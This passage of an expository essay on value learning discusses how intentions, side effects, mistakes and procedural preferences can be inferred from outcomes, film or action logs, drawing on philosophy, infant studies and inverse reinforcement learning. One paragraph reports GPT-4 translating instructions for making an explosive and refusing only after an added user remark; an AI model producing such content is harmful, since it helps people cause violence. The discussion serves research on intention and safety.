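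Researchers can avoid some of these problems by controlling who arranges a scene. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), 72 online workers each arranged six sets of household objects in one simulated setting, producing 432 arrangements. Each worked separately, so no housemate or landlord affected the result. But even a free choice can have several explanations. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Meng and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) distinguishes four reasons for putting an object somewhere: it fits well there, it is within easy reach, it belongs with the things around it, or people expect to find it there. All four could explain why a mug is beside the kettle.

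These mistakes matter more because the inferred reward tends to favour whatever already exists. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" and concludes that a robot will usually need other evidence before it changes anything. In Bob's room, the inferred reward would give the robot no reason to tidy up, even if he had asked it to. Shah and Krasheninnikov would prefer the robot to notice such a conflict and ask the person what to do, but in their experiments they added the inferred reward to the specified one.

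## Intended results, side effects, accidents and failed attempts

A carpet that stays clean while people cross the room ten times is good evidence of what they want, because it results from many choices. A single event is harder to interpret. Suppose a camera shows a broken window with a stone on the floor inside, and nobody nearby. The table lists five kinds of result and one way each could have led to this scene.

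| Kind of result | Definition | What could have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The person wanted the result for its own sake | Someone with a grudge threw the stone to break the window |
| Means | The person brought it about in order to reach a further result | A passer-by smelled gas and broke the window to let it out |
| Foreseen side effect | The person expected it, but it was neither the goal nor a way to the goal | Someone threw the stone at a rat on the windowsill, knowing that it would go on through the glass |
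| Accident | The person neither wanted nor expected it | Someone was throwing the stone for a dog, and it slipped |
| Missed goal | The person tried to bring it about, and it did not happen | Someone aimed at an open window upstairs to wake a friend, and hit this one |

In the last row, the person failed to wake the friend and broke the window by accident. A learner that assumes people want whatever happens would be fully right only about the person with the grudge. It would be partly right about the passer-by, who meant to break the window but only because of the gas.

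### What makes a result intended

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention by asking what the person would have done if the result had not depended on them. Take the action a that the person chose and an alternative a′, such as walking on. Now fix the result O as a would have left it, whichever action the person takes. The person intends to affect O by doing a if the alternative becomes at least as good:

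EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed)

EU (expected utility) is the average of how much the person values each possible outcome, weighted by how likely the person thinks that outcome is.

Suppose each of the five people loses 1 point from the effort of throwing. The person with the grudge gains 5 from a broken window, and the others each lose 2. Letting out the gas is worth 10, getting rid of the rat 5, the dog's game 3 and waking the friend 5. The dog's owner expects to hit the window 1% of the time. The person with the sleeping friend expects to wake the friend 70% of the time and to break the wrong window 10% of the time.

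| Thrower | Throws | Walks on, with the window's fate fixed | Intended to break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a grudge | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Smelled gas | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| Saw a rat | 2 | −2 | No |
| Was playing with a dog | 1.98 | −0.02 | No |
| Wanted to wake a friend | 2.3 | −0.2 | No |

The same test shows what the other throwers did intend. If the rat were certain to leave, walking on would be worth 5 instead of 2. If the friend were as likely to wake without the stone as with it, walking on would be worth 3.5 instead of 2.3. This thrower therefore intended to affect whether the friend woke, even though the friend stayed asleep.

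To tell whether someone broke the window out of a grudge or to let the gas out, we can hold constant what happens to the gas instead of what happens to the window. If the gas were going to escape anyway, the passer-by would leave the window alone, but the person with the grudge would still throw something at it.

Some people act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She would still donate if only one of these were guaranteed. Both definitions therefore allow the test to guarantee a set of results together, provided that no smaller set would change the person's choice. This condition excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives, because guaranteeing it makes no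 difference to her choice.

The inequality shows which results someone intended to affect, but not in which direction. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who removes part of a patient's lung because nothing else could cure the cancer. The patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. They add a step that takes the intended result to be the best one that the person considered possible.

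Ward and colleagues object that the best possible result may be beyond anyone's control. For example, a recommendation algorithm does best when a viewer happens to fall asleep with the app running. The added step would make this the intended result, although the algorithm cannot bring it about. Their own definition holds particular results fixed in particular circumstances. They prove that under this definition, someone can intentionally cause a result only if they believe their decision is a cause of it.

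### How the description changes the answer

Whether a result counts as a means can depend on how the analyst divides the scene into events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which a lever can divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model represents the collision and the man's death as separate events, whoever pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death. If it represents them as one event, that person intends the death.

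The same difficulty arises with the passer-by who smelled gas. If "the glass is destroyed" and "there is an opening" are separate variables, the passer-by intended only the opening. If a single variable records whether the window is broken, the passer-by intended to break it.

Which results a person intends also depends on the alternative. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is a different job at the same pay. Neither film of him at work nor a log of everything he did there would show the alternative.

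### Changing the result to see who stops

The calculations for the window use each thrower's preferences, which are what a value learner is trying to find. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version that needs only behaviour. It involves fixing the result in the real world and seeing whether the person acts differently. If they do, they intended that result, or it was part of what they intended. If somebody had already smashed the window, the passer-by would walk on, while the person chasing the rat would still throw. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that makes the best choice in every altered situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

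They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. In the usual training levels, the coin is always at the far right, so a successful run ends there with the coin collected. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one trained agent, it carried on to the end of the level as before. By the behavioural test, this agent never intended to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course for them. Researchers could not have found this difference from the end states of the original levels, or even from a complete log of the agent's actions there.

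The test can mislead when guaranteeing a result also changes what the agent knows. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until it read the user's comment, or that the comment made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, a person who finds the window already broken may stay away because they suspect a burglar.

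A value learner watching old film cannot intervene to test what someone intended, for example by smashing a window in advance. It has to rely on cases where chance or somebody else changed the result, and on a model of what people believe.

### The closed café

False beliefs are a common reason why the result of an action differs from what the person wanted. Take the person who walks to a café and finds it closed. Suppose the observer considers two wishes equally likely at first, a coffee or a walk. Someone who wants coffee has a 30% chance of being wrong about the opening hours, and will then go to the door and turn back. Someone who wants a walk has a 2% chance of turning back at exactly that door. What the observer concludes depends on the record and on the model:

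- If the record shows only that the person is at home in the evening, both wishes fit it equally well, and the odds stay even.
- If the record shows the whole route, the odds are 0.30 to 0.02, and the probability that the person wanted coffee rises to about 94%.
- If the observer has the route but assumes that people always know the opening hours, nobody who wanted coffee would have gone. The observer becomes certain that the person wanted a walk.

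Seeing the route makes the inference worse when the model doesn't allow for mistakes. A log of the person's steps would add no information, because the route already shows them.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds such mistakes into the model. Its algorithm infers a person's preferences together with their beliefs, how much they favour immediate rewards, whether they foresee this weakness, and how random their choices are. It infers all of these with the same Bayesian updating that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning applies only to the reward function.

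The data are short walks on a grid with several places to eat. Each step between squares shows which way the person moved, so an ordered list of squares would be as useful as a log of actions.

In one scene, a person takes a long route past a Noodle Shop, which is closed, and ends up at a Vegetarian Cafe. They may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, or they may have taken the long route to avoid a tempting Donut Store. The algorithm allows for several explanations. It infers that the person probably likes noodles if they were fairly sure the Noodle Shop was open, but if they knew it was closed, the walk is no evidence about whether they like noodles. Forty people wrote their own explanations of this scene, and the three kinds they gave most often were also the three the algorithm rated highest.

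Another test shows how counting end states can mislead. The person eats at a Donut Store twice and at the Vegetarian Cafe once, but on the way to the cafe they take a detour that avoids passing a Donut Store. A learner given only the places where the person ate would have inferred a preference for donuts. The algorithm, given the full walks, assigns a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe and sometimes gives in to temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is a narrow majority, and nobody can check their judgement because the person is fictional.

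Some false beliefs don't cause a detour. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who takes a drug widely known not to work. The person may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects. A log would record the same action in all three cases.

### Learning from lucky people

A result can also match what someone wanted without being a good guide to what they did. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies algorithms that learn from the actions taken in episodes that ended well. One such algorithm, Decision Transformer, predicts the next action from the situation and the total reward its user asks for.

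Their simplest example has three actions, and the record contains each of them equally often. A safe action always earns 1. One of the two gambles has an average return of −2.5, and the published figures imply that it earns 1 or loses 6 with equal probability. Suppose there are 600 episodes, 200 for each action:

1. The safe action earns 1 in all 200 of its episodes.
2. This gamble earns 1 in about 100 of its episodes and loses 6 in the others.
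3. The other gamble never earns exactly 1, so it drops out when the learner keeps only the episodes that did.
4. That leaves 300 episodes, and the person gambled in a third of them.
5. A learner that copies this mixture can expect (1/3)(−2.5) + (2/3)(1) ≈ −0.17, although the safe action would earn 1 every time.

More data doesn't help, because the selection has removed every losing gamble, so the gamble appears to win every time. Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of learner can reliably reach a goal only if selecting for that goal leaves the apparent effects of each action unchanged. They point out that final states and total rewards tend to fail this condition because chance often influences them.

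Selection can distort the preferences a value learner infers as well as the skills it learns. If the learner takes the 300 successful episodes as evidence of what careful people do, it may conclude that careful people don't mind risk. Online video could have the same effect if people post their best throws and delete the rest.

The paper's remedy is an algorithm called ESPER. It groups episodes by behaviour, so that the group gives no information about how chance turned out, and then labels each episode with its group's average return. An episode in which the gamble won is therefore still labelled −2.5. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER won 81% of games, compared with 57% for Decision Transformer.

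Decision Transformer makes its mistake even when every action is recorded, so missing actions are not the cause. They do make the mistake harder to correct, because ESPER uses actions to form its groups. A learner that had only video would first have to distinguish the gamblers from the cautious workers. That would be easy if they stood at different tables, but if the video showed only how much money people took home, a lucky gambler and a cautious worker would look the same.

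### Goals that leave no trace

When people fail, the end state may contain nothing of what they wanted. Suppose a gardener sows a rare flower in every pot each spring, but only 20% of the pots bloom. A learner sees the pots only in summer and assumes that the gardener decides what grows. Using the earlier choice model for the commuter, it infers that the gardener values flowers about 1.4 points less than bare soil (log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.4), even though the gardener tried to grow them in every pot.

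Film of the sowing would correct this mistake. Knowing how hard the flower is to grow would also correct it. If only 20% of sown pots flower, and 20% of all the pots are in flower, then the gardener sowed them all. But when the learner sees only a single failure, it has to work out the goal from the attempt itself.

Young children seem to infer what someone intended from failed attempts. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested 40 children aged 18 months with five unfamiliar objects. Some of the children watched an adult try three times to do something with each object and fail every time. When he pulled at the ends of a toy dumbbell, one hand slipped off. When he tried to hang a loop on a prong, he dropped it too far left, then too far right, then too low. He gave no sign of failure in words or facial expression. These children had never seen either result, but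 they tended to pull the dumbbell apart and hang up the loop, about as often as children who had watched him succeed.

In a second experiment, a mechanical device with pincers gripped the dumbbell and slipped off in the same way. Children who watched the device pulled the dumbbell apart less often than those who had watched a person. Meltzoff concluded that at this age children already understand people, but not objects, as having goals and intentions.

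### What infants did with only the start and the end

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, suggested a simpler explanation. The children may have worked out what to do from the objects, since beads fit into a cup and a loop fits over a prong. The researchers repeated the experiment with 40 infants of about 19 months and added a group whose situation was close to outcome-only learning. These infants saw the objects before and after the adult succeeded, but a screen hid everything he did in between.

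The table shows how often the infants in each group performed the intended act.

| What the infants saw | Within 20 seconds | As their first action |
|---|---|---|
| The adult succeeding | 76% | 60% |
| The adult failing three times | 54% | 32% |
| Only the start and the end | 48% | 26% |
| The adult handling the objects in other ways | 25% | 12% |

Infants who saw only the start and the end did nearly as well over 20 seconds as those who watched the failed attempts. But with ten infants in a group, the 48% was not reliably different from the 76% or the 25%. Only the infants who had watched the adult succeed stood out in their first actions. Huang and colleagues argue that infants who had understood the adult's intention should have carried it out straight away.

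These results show that reproducing an outcome is poor evidence of understanding why someone wanted it. They don't explain why the mechanical pincers, which moved the same dumbbell in the same way, had less effect on the children. That comparison involved only one of the five objects, though, and the strange machine may also have puzzled them.

In an earlier experiment described by Huang and colleagues, Bellagamba and Tomasello showed infants only the end state. Eighteen-month-olds then performed the act that produces it less often than after watching failed attempts. They had not seen how the objects looked at the start, so they may not have known what had changed.

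The results with the pincers also do not show that infants treat only humans as agents. The review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants and toddlers* reports that infants as young as six and a half months could identify the goals of a humanoid robot, but that 17-month-olds followed a human's gaze more often than a robot's. Infants appear to respond to signs that something is an agent, and a machine watching film would need its own method for selecting which moving things to treat as agents.

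### Why did the adult do it that way?

Gergely, Bekkering and Király tested in 2002 whether infants take an actor's circumstances into account. An adult switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, about two thirds of 14-month-olds later copied the head touch. When she was using her hands to hold a blanket around her shoulders, only about a fifth did, and the others used their hands. The researchers concluded that the infants had treated the head touch as a deliberate choice when her hands were free and as a workaround when they were occupied.

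Later experiments found a similar pattern in 12-month-olds. The infants copied an adult's unusual way of doing something more often when the adult could have done it another way than when a barrier forced the adult to do it that way.

Other researchers doubt that infants reason about choices here. Paulus and colleagues pointed out that an infant has to lean on its hands to reach the lamp with its head. Infants could therefore match the movement of the adult with free hands, who had put them on the table, but not that of the adult with the blanket. Beisert and colleagues proposed that the blanket distracted the infants. If either explanation is right, it was only a coincidence that the infants' behaviour depended on why the adult used her head.

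The circumstances matter to a value learner however the infants' behavior is explained. Both adults turned the lamp on, and a log would record the same head touch for both. The two cases differ in the state before the action, which shows whether the adult's hands were free. Film often captures this, but a bare list of actions would omit it.

Other experiments give the child spoken cues as well as movements. In a task described in *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, an adult flaps the lid of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!" The box opens, and the child passes by copying only the button press. The adult's words mark which act was the accident, so a silent film of the scene would lack the most direct evidence of what the adult intended.

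A visible failure can also show what a tool is for. In an experiment described in *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?*, 70 infants aged 16 months could use a rake to retrieve a toy car. Some had watched an adult just use the rake. Others had first seen her reach unsuccessfully for the car and heard her say "I can't get it". *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions* reports that infants who saw the intention first were more likely to learn to use the tool. The failed reach showed that she wanted the car and needed the rake only to get it.

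Researchers also dispute what Meltzoff's task measures. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* explains that a desire is satisfied once the desired outcome occurs, while an intention is satisfied only when the person carries it out. The adult may have wanted the dumbbell in two pieces, or may have wanted to pull it apart himself. Handing him two halves would satisfy only the first wish, so a machine trying to help him would need to distinguish these goals.

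### Goals inferred from moving shapes

In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much people and programs can infer from movement alone. They generated 500 animations in which two simple shapes move around a flat space with walls, objects and four landmarks. Each shape has one of 36 possible goals, such as taking a particular object to a particular corner or keeping the other shape away from it. The researchers set these goals, so they could check whether answers were correct, not just whether observers agreed.

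Their model, SIMPLE, receives the paths of the shapes and objects but not the forces that the shapes apply:

1. It proposes goals for both shapes, how each feels about the other, and how strong each is.
2. It simulates what two such shapes would do, using a planner to choose their actions and a physics engine to work out the results.
3. It compares the simulated paths with the real ones. The further apart they are, the less probable the proposal.
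4. It picks a stretch where the paths differ, revises the proposal to fit it better, and repeats.

Across 100 test animations, 200 people identified the goals correctly 78% of the time and the relationship between the shapes 89% of the time. With one exception, SIMPLE's accuracy did not differ reliably from theirs. A version of SIMPLE without the physics, a neural network trained on the animations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro (a general-purpose model from 2025) all did worse.

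The exception was animations in which both shapes want the same object in different places, where SIMPLE identified 59% of the goals and people identified 76%. Each shape frustrates the other only as a side effect of pursuing its own goal, but SIMPLE often mistook this for deliberate obstruction, which is the goal in another type of animation. In one example, a green shape takes a blue circle from a red shape to carry it to a different landmark, and SIMPLE inferred that the green shape's goal was to keep the circle away from the red shape's landmark.

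A log of forces would help with some of these errors. The neural network often mistook a tug-of-war for cooperation because both shapes and the object move together, and a log would show the shapes pulling in opposite directions. But the green shape would apply the same forces to take the circle whether it wanted the circle or wanted to thwart the red shape. What it does afterwards is better evidence, such as whether it continues to its own landmark once the red shape has given up.

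Like Chandra and colleagues' model, SIMPLE needs a description of how its world works and a list of possible goals, and ordinary film provides neither.

### When effort and correction are enough

Those who favour learning from film can reply that a state sequence contains far more than a result. It often shows people straining, going out of their way and trying again, and repeated attempts are especially strong evidence of what someone is trying to do. Suppose someone trying to hang the loop on the prong drops it close by half the time, and someone without that aim does so one time in ten. One near miss then multiplies the odds that the person has that aim by five. Three near misses multiply the odds by 125, if the misses are independent.

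Near misses can also stand in for Ward and colleagues' experiment of fixing a result in advance. If the stone scares off the rat without touching the glass, a person chasing the rat stops, but a person with a grudge throws again. If the window breaks and the rat stays, the person chasing the rat is the one who throws again. An observer can therefore tell a goal from a side effect from film alone, by seeing which result ends the effort.

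This works under fairly demanding conditions. The two results must sometimes occur separately, and the film must continue long enough to show what the person does next. The person must also notice what happened and be free to try again. Someone who breaks a window by accident and someone who wanted to break it only once will both stop after one stone, so their later behavior doesn't distinguish them.

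Some results always occur together. Every time the passer-by lets gas out through a window that won't open, the glass breaks too, so film of this can't show whether the broken glass mattered to them, however much of it there is. If the window could open, and they opened it without breaking the glass, that would settle the question.

People can also hide what they intend. Ward and colleagues describe Bob, who sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. If he wants the fire to look like an accident, he will also run for a bucket of water, and the effort and correction shown in the film will be faked.

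## Whether the way a result comes about belongs to the outcome

A learner could know what everyone in a film intended and still ignore how they went about it. In the pharmacy example, a learner that scores only the result will treat the customer who pays and the customer who steals alike. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the result includes how it came about.

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two meanings of "outcome" in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). A culmination outcome is only the final result, such as a customer at home with the medicine. A comprehensive outcome also includes the process of choice, such as who chose and what other options they had.

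### The armchair and the last mango

In one of Sen's examples, one chair at a garden party is clearly the most comfortable. A guest would be delighted if the host insisted they sit in it, but doesn't like to grab it, so they take a harder chair. In another, someone who prefers mangoes to apples won't take the last mango from a basket, but is glad to have it if somebody else insists they take it.

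Neither person is confused or acting against their own wishes. The guest would rather have the armchair than a hard chair, but would rather not be the one who claims it. Both preferences can stay the same all afternoon. Sen concludes that people like this can still be maximising, as long as the theory includes their preferences about the process.

A learner that sees only culminations can misread a person's preferences. Suppose someone values a mango at 3, an apple at 2, and the act of taking the last mango at −2. They prefer a mango by 1 when the basket is full, and an apple by 1 when only one mango is left among several apples. In the choice model used earlier for the commuter, they take a mango 73% of the time from the full basket and 27% of the time when there is only one. If the two kinds of basket are equally common, a record of only what the person ate will be half mangoes and half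 apples. The learner will infer that the person has no preference between the fruits and doesn't mind taking the last mango.

A picture of each basket beforehand would correct this, if the learner's reward function can depend on what was in the basket. The two percentages then give a preference of 1 for mangoes and a penalty of 2 for taking the last one. But pictures before and after don't show whether the person took the last mango or the host handed it over. Suppose the host hands it over on 40% of the days when one mango is left. The person then eats the last mango on about 56% of those days, and a learner that treats every case as the person's own choice will estimate the penalty at about 0.75 instead of 2.

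Some polite behaviour fits no ranking of the culminations. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, take an example from Sen in which a guest must not choose the biggest piece of cake. When the host offers a large, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take either of the smaller two, so a ranking of the pieces must place those two equal. When the large piece is gone, the guest may take only the small one, because the medium piece is now the biggest. The ranking must then place small above medium, which contradicts the tie.

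The obvious repair is to describe the options more finely, so that "the medium piece when it is the biggest" and "the medium piece when there is a bigger one" become different options. Dietrich and List warn against carrying this too far. If the description of each option includes everything about the occasion, no option occurs twice, and every rule will fit some ranking. Such a ranking only lists the rule's choices, so a learner could use it to explain every choice it had seen but still be unable to predict the next ones. Dietrich and List prefer to say which properties matter and how they weigh against each other. For the cake, the only property needed is whether a piece is the biggest on offer.

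### Evidence that people care about procedures

There is evidence that real people, like Sen's imaginary guests, care about more than culminations. Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, use "procedural utility" to mean the value people get from how an outcome comes about. Frey and Stutzer (2005), in *Beyond outcomes*, trace it to the institutions that make decisions, activities that people like for their own sake, and how other people treat them.

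To measure the first, Frey and Stutzer compared Swiss citizens with foreigners in the same cantons, who live under the same policies but cannot vote on them. People in cantons with stronger rights to take part in politics reported greater satisfaction, and the difference was larger for citizens. This is suggestive, but citizens may vote for policies that suit citizens, so part of their extra satisfaction may come from the results.

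Benz and Frey similarly found that self-employed people were more satisfied with their jobs than employees, even after allowing for earnings and hours, and attributed this to their greater freedom to make their own decisions. Here too, another possible explanation is that people who start businesses are unusually fond of their work to begin with.

Experiments can hold the result fixed and change only how it comes about. *Process Utility and the Effect of Inaction Frames* compares getting something by acting with getting it by doing nothing, and reports that switching between the two can reverse which of two outcomes people choose. The study treats this as a preference about the process. A sceptic could call it a mistake, since the wording of the question leads people to choose the option they like less. A value learner should respect a preference but correct for a mistake, and the choices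 are consistent with either.

### Equal deaths, different plans

The longest-running dispute over whether it matters how a result comes about concerns harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The doctrine holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause that harm as a means to the same good. The good must be large enough to justify the harm, and plausible versions also require people to minimize the harm. So a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the death would be only a side effect.

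The trolley on the loop, from the earlier discussion of intention, has two closely matched versions. In the first, the man on the loop is heavy enough to stop the trolley before it comes round and hits the five people. In the second, a heavy object on the loop will stop the trolley, and the man is standing in front of it. Pulling the lever kills one person and saves five in both versions, but the rescue depends on hitting the man only in the first.

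In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) asked people online about both versions. Of those asked, 56% said pulling the lever was permissible when the man's body stopped the trolley, compared with 72% when the object did. The overall pattern of judgements fitted double effect and varied little with age, gender, education or religion. However, the 16-point difference is much smaller than the gap between two better-known cases, where 85% approved of turning the trolley onto an ordinary side track and 12% approved of pushing a man in front of it. Most of that larger gap must come from something other than the difference between means and side effects.

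Whether a harm involved physical contact could count as part of the outcome. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, asked people to justify their verdicts on similar cases. People generally mentioned that harming someone by touching them is worse and that harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions, but not that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect. A learner that asked people to list their moral principles would therefore probably miss the last principle, even if it affects their judgements.

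Defenders of the doctrine can point to the victim's role in the plan. The rescuer needs the heavy man to stay in danger, because the rescue would fail if he stepped off the loop. If the man in front of the object stepped off, the rescue would work just as well and nobody would die. The philosopher Warren Quinn reformulated the doctrine around this difference. He held that harming people is harder to justify when we deliberately involve them in a plan that depends on their involvement than when the plan would work without them.

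The difference also affects what people do next. Suppose a terror bomber aims to kill civilians to break the enemy's will, while a tactical bomber aims to destroy a military target and expects the same number of civilian deaths. If the civilians reach a shelter in time, only the terror bomber has a reason to go after them.

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their outcomes, can accept all this and still deny that it makes one raid worse than the other. The terror bomber may be the more dangerous person to trust with an aircraft, but if the two raids have the same military result and kill the same people, the pilot's purpose makes no difference to the people below. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who was not a consequentialist, raised a related objection. She argued that when a pilot asks whether a raid is permissible, the answer should depend on the target, the people near it and the war. It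 would be strange to reply that it depends on what the pilot hopes for.

Another worry is that people decide what counts as a means only after deciding what is wrong. If someone turned a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower, many people would say that person intended the workman's death. They would deny it if the person had done so to save five others, even though the death plays the same part in both plans. Joshua Knobe's experiments found that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, so their descriptions of means and side effects are not neutral evidence for a principle about them.

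These objections count against the doctrine as a guide to what is right. They are weaker against the claim that people care about the distinction, and a value learner would be trying to find out what people care about. If the consequentialist is right, the learner can either copy people's judgements or correct them, the same choice it faces with action and inaction.

A record of the actions would add little here. Film of the loop can show whether there is a heavy object behind the man, and a log of actions would add only that somebody pulled the lever. If the two bombers drop the same bombs on the same buildings, neither film nor a log of the raid would show which was which.

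### Writing the act into the outcome

Someone who wants to judge actions by outcomes, but thinks it matters how a result comes about, can count the process as part of the outcome. Philosophers call this consequentialising. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes Dreier's method from *Structures of normative theories* (1993), which is to take whatever features of an action a moral theory considers relevant and "build them into the consequences". If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. Brown allows for this by treating the outcome of an action as the whole world that would exist if the person performed it. That world includes the action, so if someone steals medicine, the outcome includes the theft as well as the medicine.

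Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that the recipe works for every plausible moral theory. Brown disagrees. Suppose a killer will murder two people unless you murder one. Many people think you must not do it, but counting murders as bad consequences gives the opposite answer, because two are worse than one. To forbid your murder, your ranking must put the world where you murder at the bottom, and the killer's ranking must put the world where the killer murders at the bottom. Brown argues that there is then no single good for everyone to maximise, so the theory is not consequentialist. Portmore and others accept rankings that differ from person to person because they think people have a special responsibility for their own actions.

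Brown's other two obstacles are theories that sometimes make every option wrong, and theories in which the verdict on two options depends on what else is available. A theory of the second kind might permit any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one. If the options provide 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so 100 is permissible and 80 is not. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the threshold falls to 80, so both are permissible. As with the cake, a fixed ranking would have to put the 100 above the 80 in one case and level with it in the other.

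The first obstacle matters when a robot adopts a reward function it learned from a person, though it seems harmless for a single robot that needs only its own. A shopper who never steals may want not to be a thief, or may want as little theft as possible. Film of the shopper paying is consistent with both aims. A robot with the second aim would steal once to prevent two thefts, while a robot with the first would refuse.

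Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, rewrites an absolute ban on lying as an infinite penalty that each person attaches to their own lies. But a robot that plans by averaging over possible results would then assign minus infinity both to an action that is certain to lead to a lie and to one with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, so it could not prefer the safer action. A large finite penalty avoids this problem, but then a large enough benefit will justify a lie.

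Critics also object that consequentialising gets the explanation backwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* traces this objection to E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross, who thought that broken promises are bad because breaking them is wrong. Defenders reply that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring one outcome to another. Seth Lazar doesn't need to settle the matter, because he rewrites a non-consequentialist theory in consequentialist form only to apply decision theory to cases where the facts are uncertain.

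A robot designer is in much the same position as Lazar, with one difference. If two theories agree on what to do in every possible case, a robot will act the same way under either, even if the theories give different reasons. But a learner has evidence from only some cases. In the pharmacy example, honest and frightened customers behave alike until the alarm breaks.

### Adding the last action to the state

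The same device is available in a Markov decision process. Suppose the true reward is R(s,a), so it depends on the action. Now build a second model in which each state also records how the person got there:

1. When the person takes action a in state s and arrives in s', the new model's state is the triple (s, a, s').
2. The probability of arriving there is still T(s'|s,a), because only the person's present situation and action affect what happens next.
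3. The triple gets the score R(s,a)/γ. The score now arrives one step later than it did before, and dividing by γ cancels the extra discount.

Write R⁺ for the new reward. Starting from the same situation, any way of behaving earns the same total in both models:

Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ R⁺(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

The same policies are therefore best, even though R⁺ depends only on states. In the pharmacy, the state "at the door" becomes two states, "at the door having paid" and "at the door having stolen". The customers' preference for paying, earlier calculated as 3.89, becomes the difference between these states' scores. If γ is 0.9, that difference is 3.89/0.9, or about 4.32.

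So a reward on states can distinguish paying from stealing once the states record the difference. This can make the model much larger, as one with 1,000 states and 10 actions could need up to 10 million triples of state, action and next state. In practice, a single extra entry, such as the earlier "has paid", may be enough.

Remembering only the last action is not always enough. If the ladder's owner gave permission by telephone yesterday, the last action before the borrower picked it up was probably walking to the shed, so the state would have to keep a record of the permission. A designer could store the whole history to be safe, but then no state would ever recur, which is the same problem as in Dietrich and List's cake example.

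The change also removes what made state-only rewards attractive. The theorems on carrying a learned reward to a new environment depended on ruling out most rewards that involve actions. In the enlarged model, every reward that depends on actions is also a reward on states, so requiring a state reward no longer rules any of them out. Consequentialising faces the same objection, because the claim that only outcomes matter means less when a theory can count more things as outcomes.

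### The entry that the film leaves blank

Enlarging the state changes what a reward function can express but adds nothing to the film. Film of the pharmacy shows the customer at the shelf and then at the door, which are the first and last entries of the triple, but not the action, which is the middle entry. The difference in score between the two "at the door" states is therefore as undetermined as the difference between paying and stealing was. In the earlier count of open dimensions, moving the action into the state changes neither k, the number of actions, nor r, the number of independent effects.

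A designer can likewise score taking the last mango differently from accepting it from the host, but the learner needs to find out which happened. A receipt in the customer's hand or a recording of the host's voice could supply the missing information.

Including the entry is still useful in practice, even when no camera can fill it. A model with only one state for "at the door" implies that nobody minds theft. With two states, the learner can stay uncertain about that until it has other evidence. When the shopkeeper later tells the robot that customers must pay, the learner can use that information to give the two states different values.

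## How rewards are learned from video and what they score

Methods that turn video into a reward usually score something visible, without trying to fill in the missing actions. They score how often each state occurs, how much time separates two frames, what order the frames come in, or which way objects move. A robot then practises until it earns a high score.

The score isn't much use unless the robot receives it throughout the task. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a signal at the end shows only whether the robot finished, not whether it was making progress, standing still or undoing earlier work.

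### How often each state occurs

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, worked with lists of states from simulated robots, before most of the current video methods existed. Their training signal is ρ_E(s), the share of time that an expert spends in each state s. The algorithm learns a reward r(s) for states alone by repeating three steps:

1. It trains a policy on the current reward.
2. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's states from the learner's. If the classifier gives a state probability D of being the expert's, then D/(1 − D) estimates how many times more often the expert visits it.
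3. It adjusts the reward to shrink the mismatch between the two sets of frequencies.

Their main result is an exact formula for the third step. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ρ_E‖ρ) measures the mismatch, its gradient is

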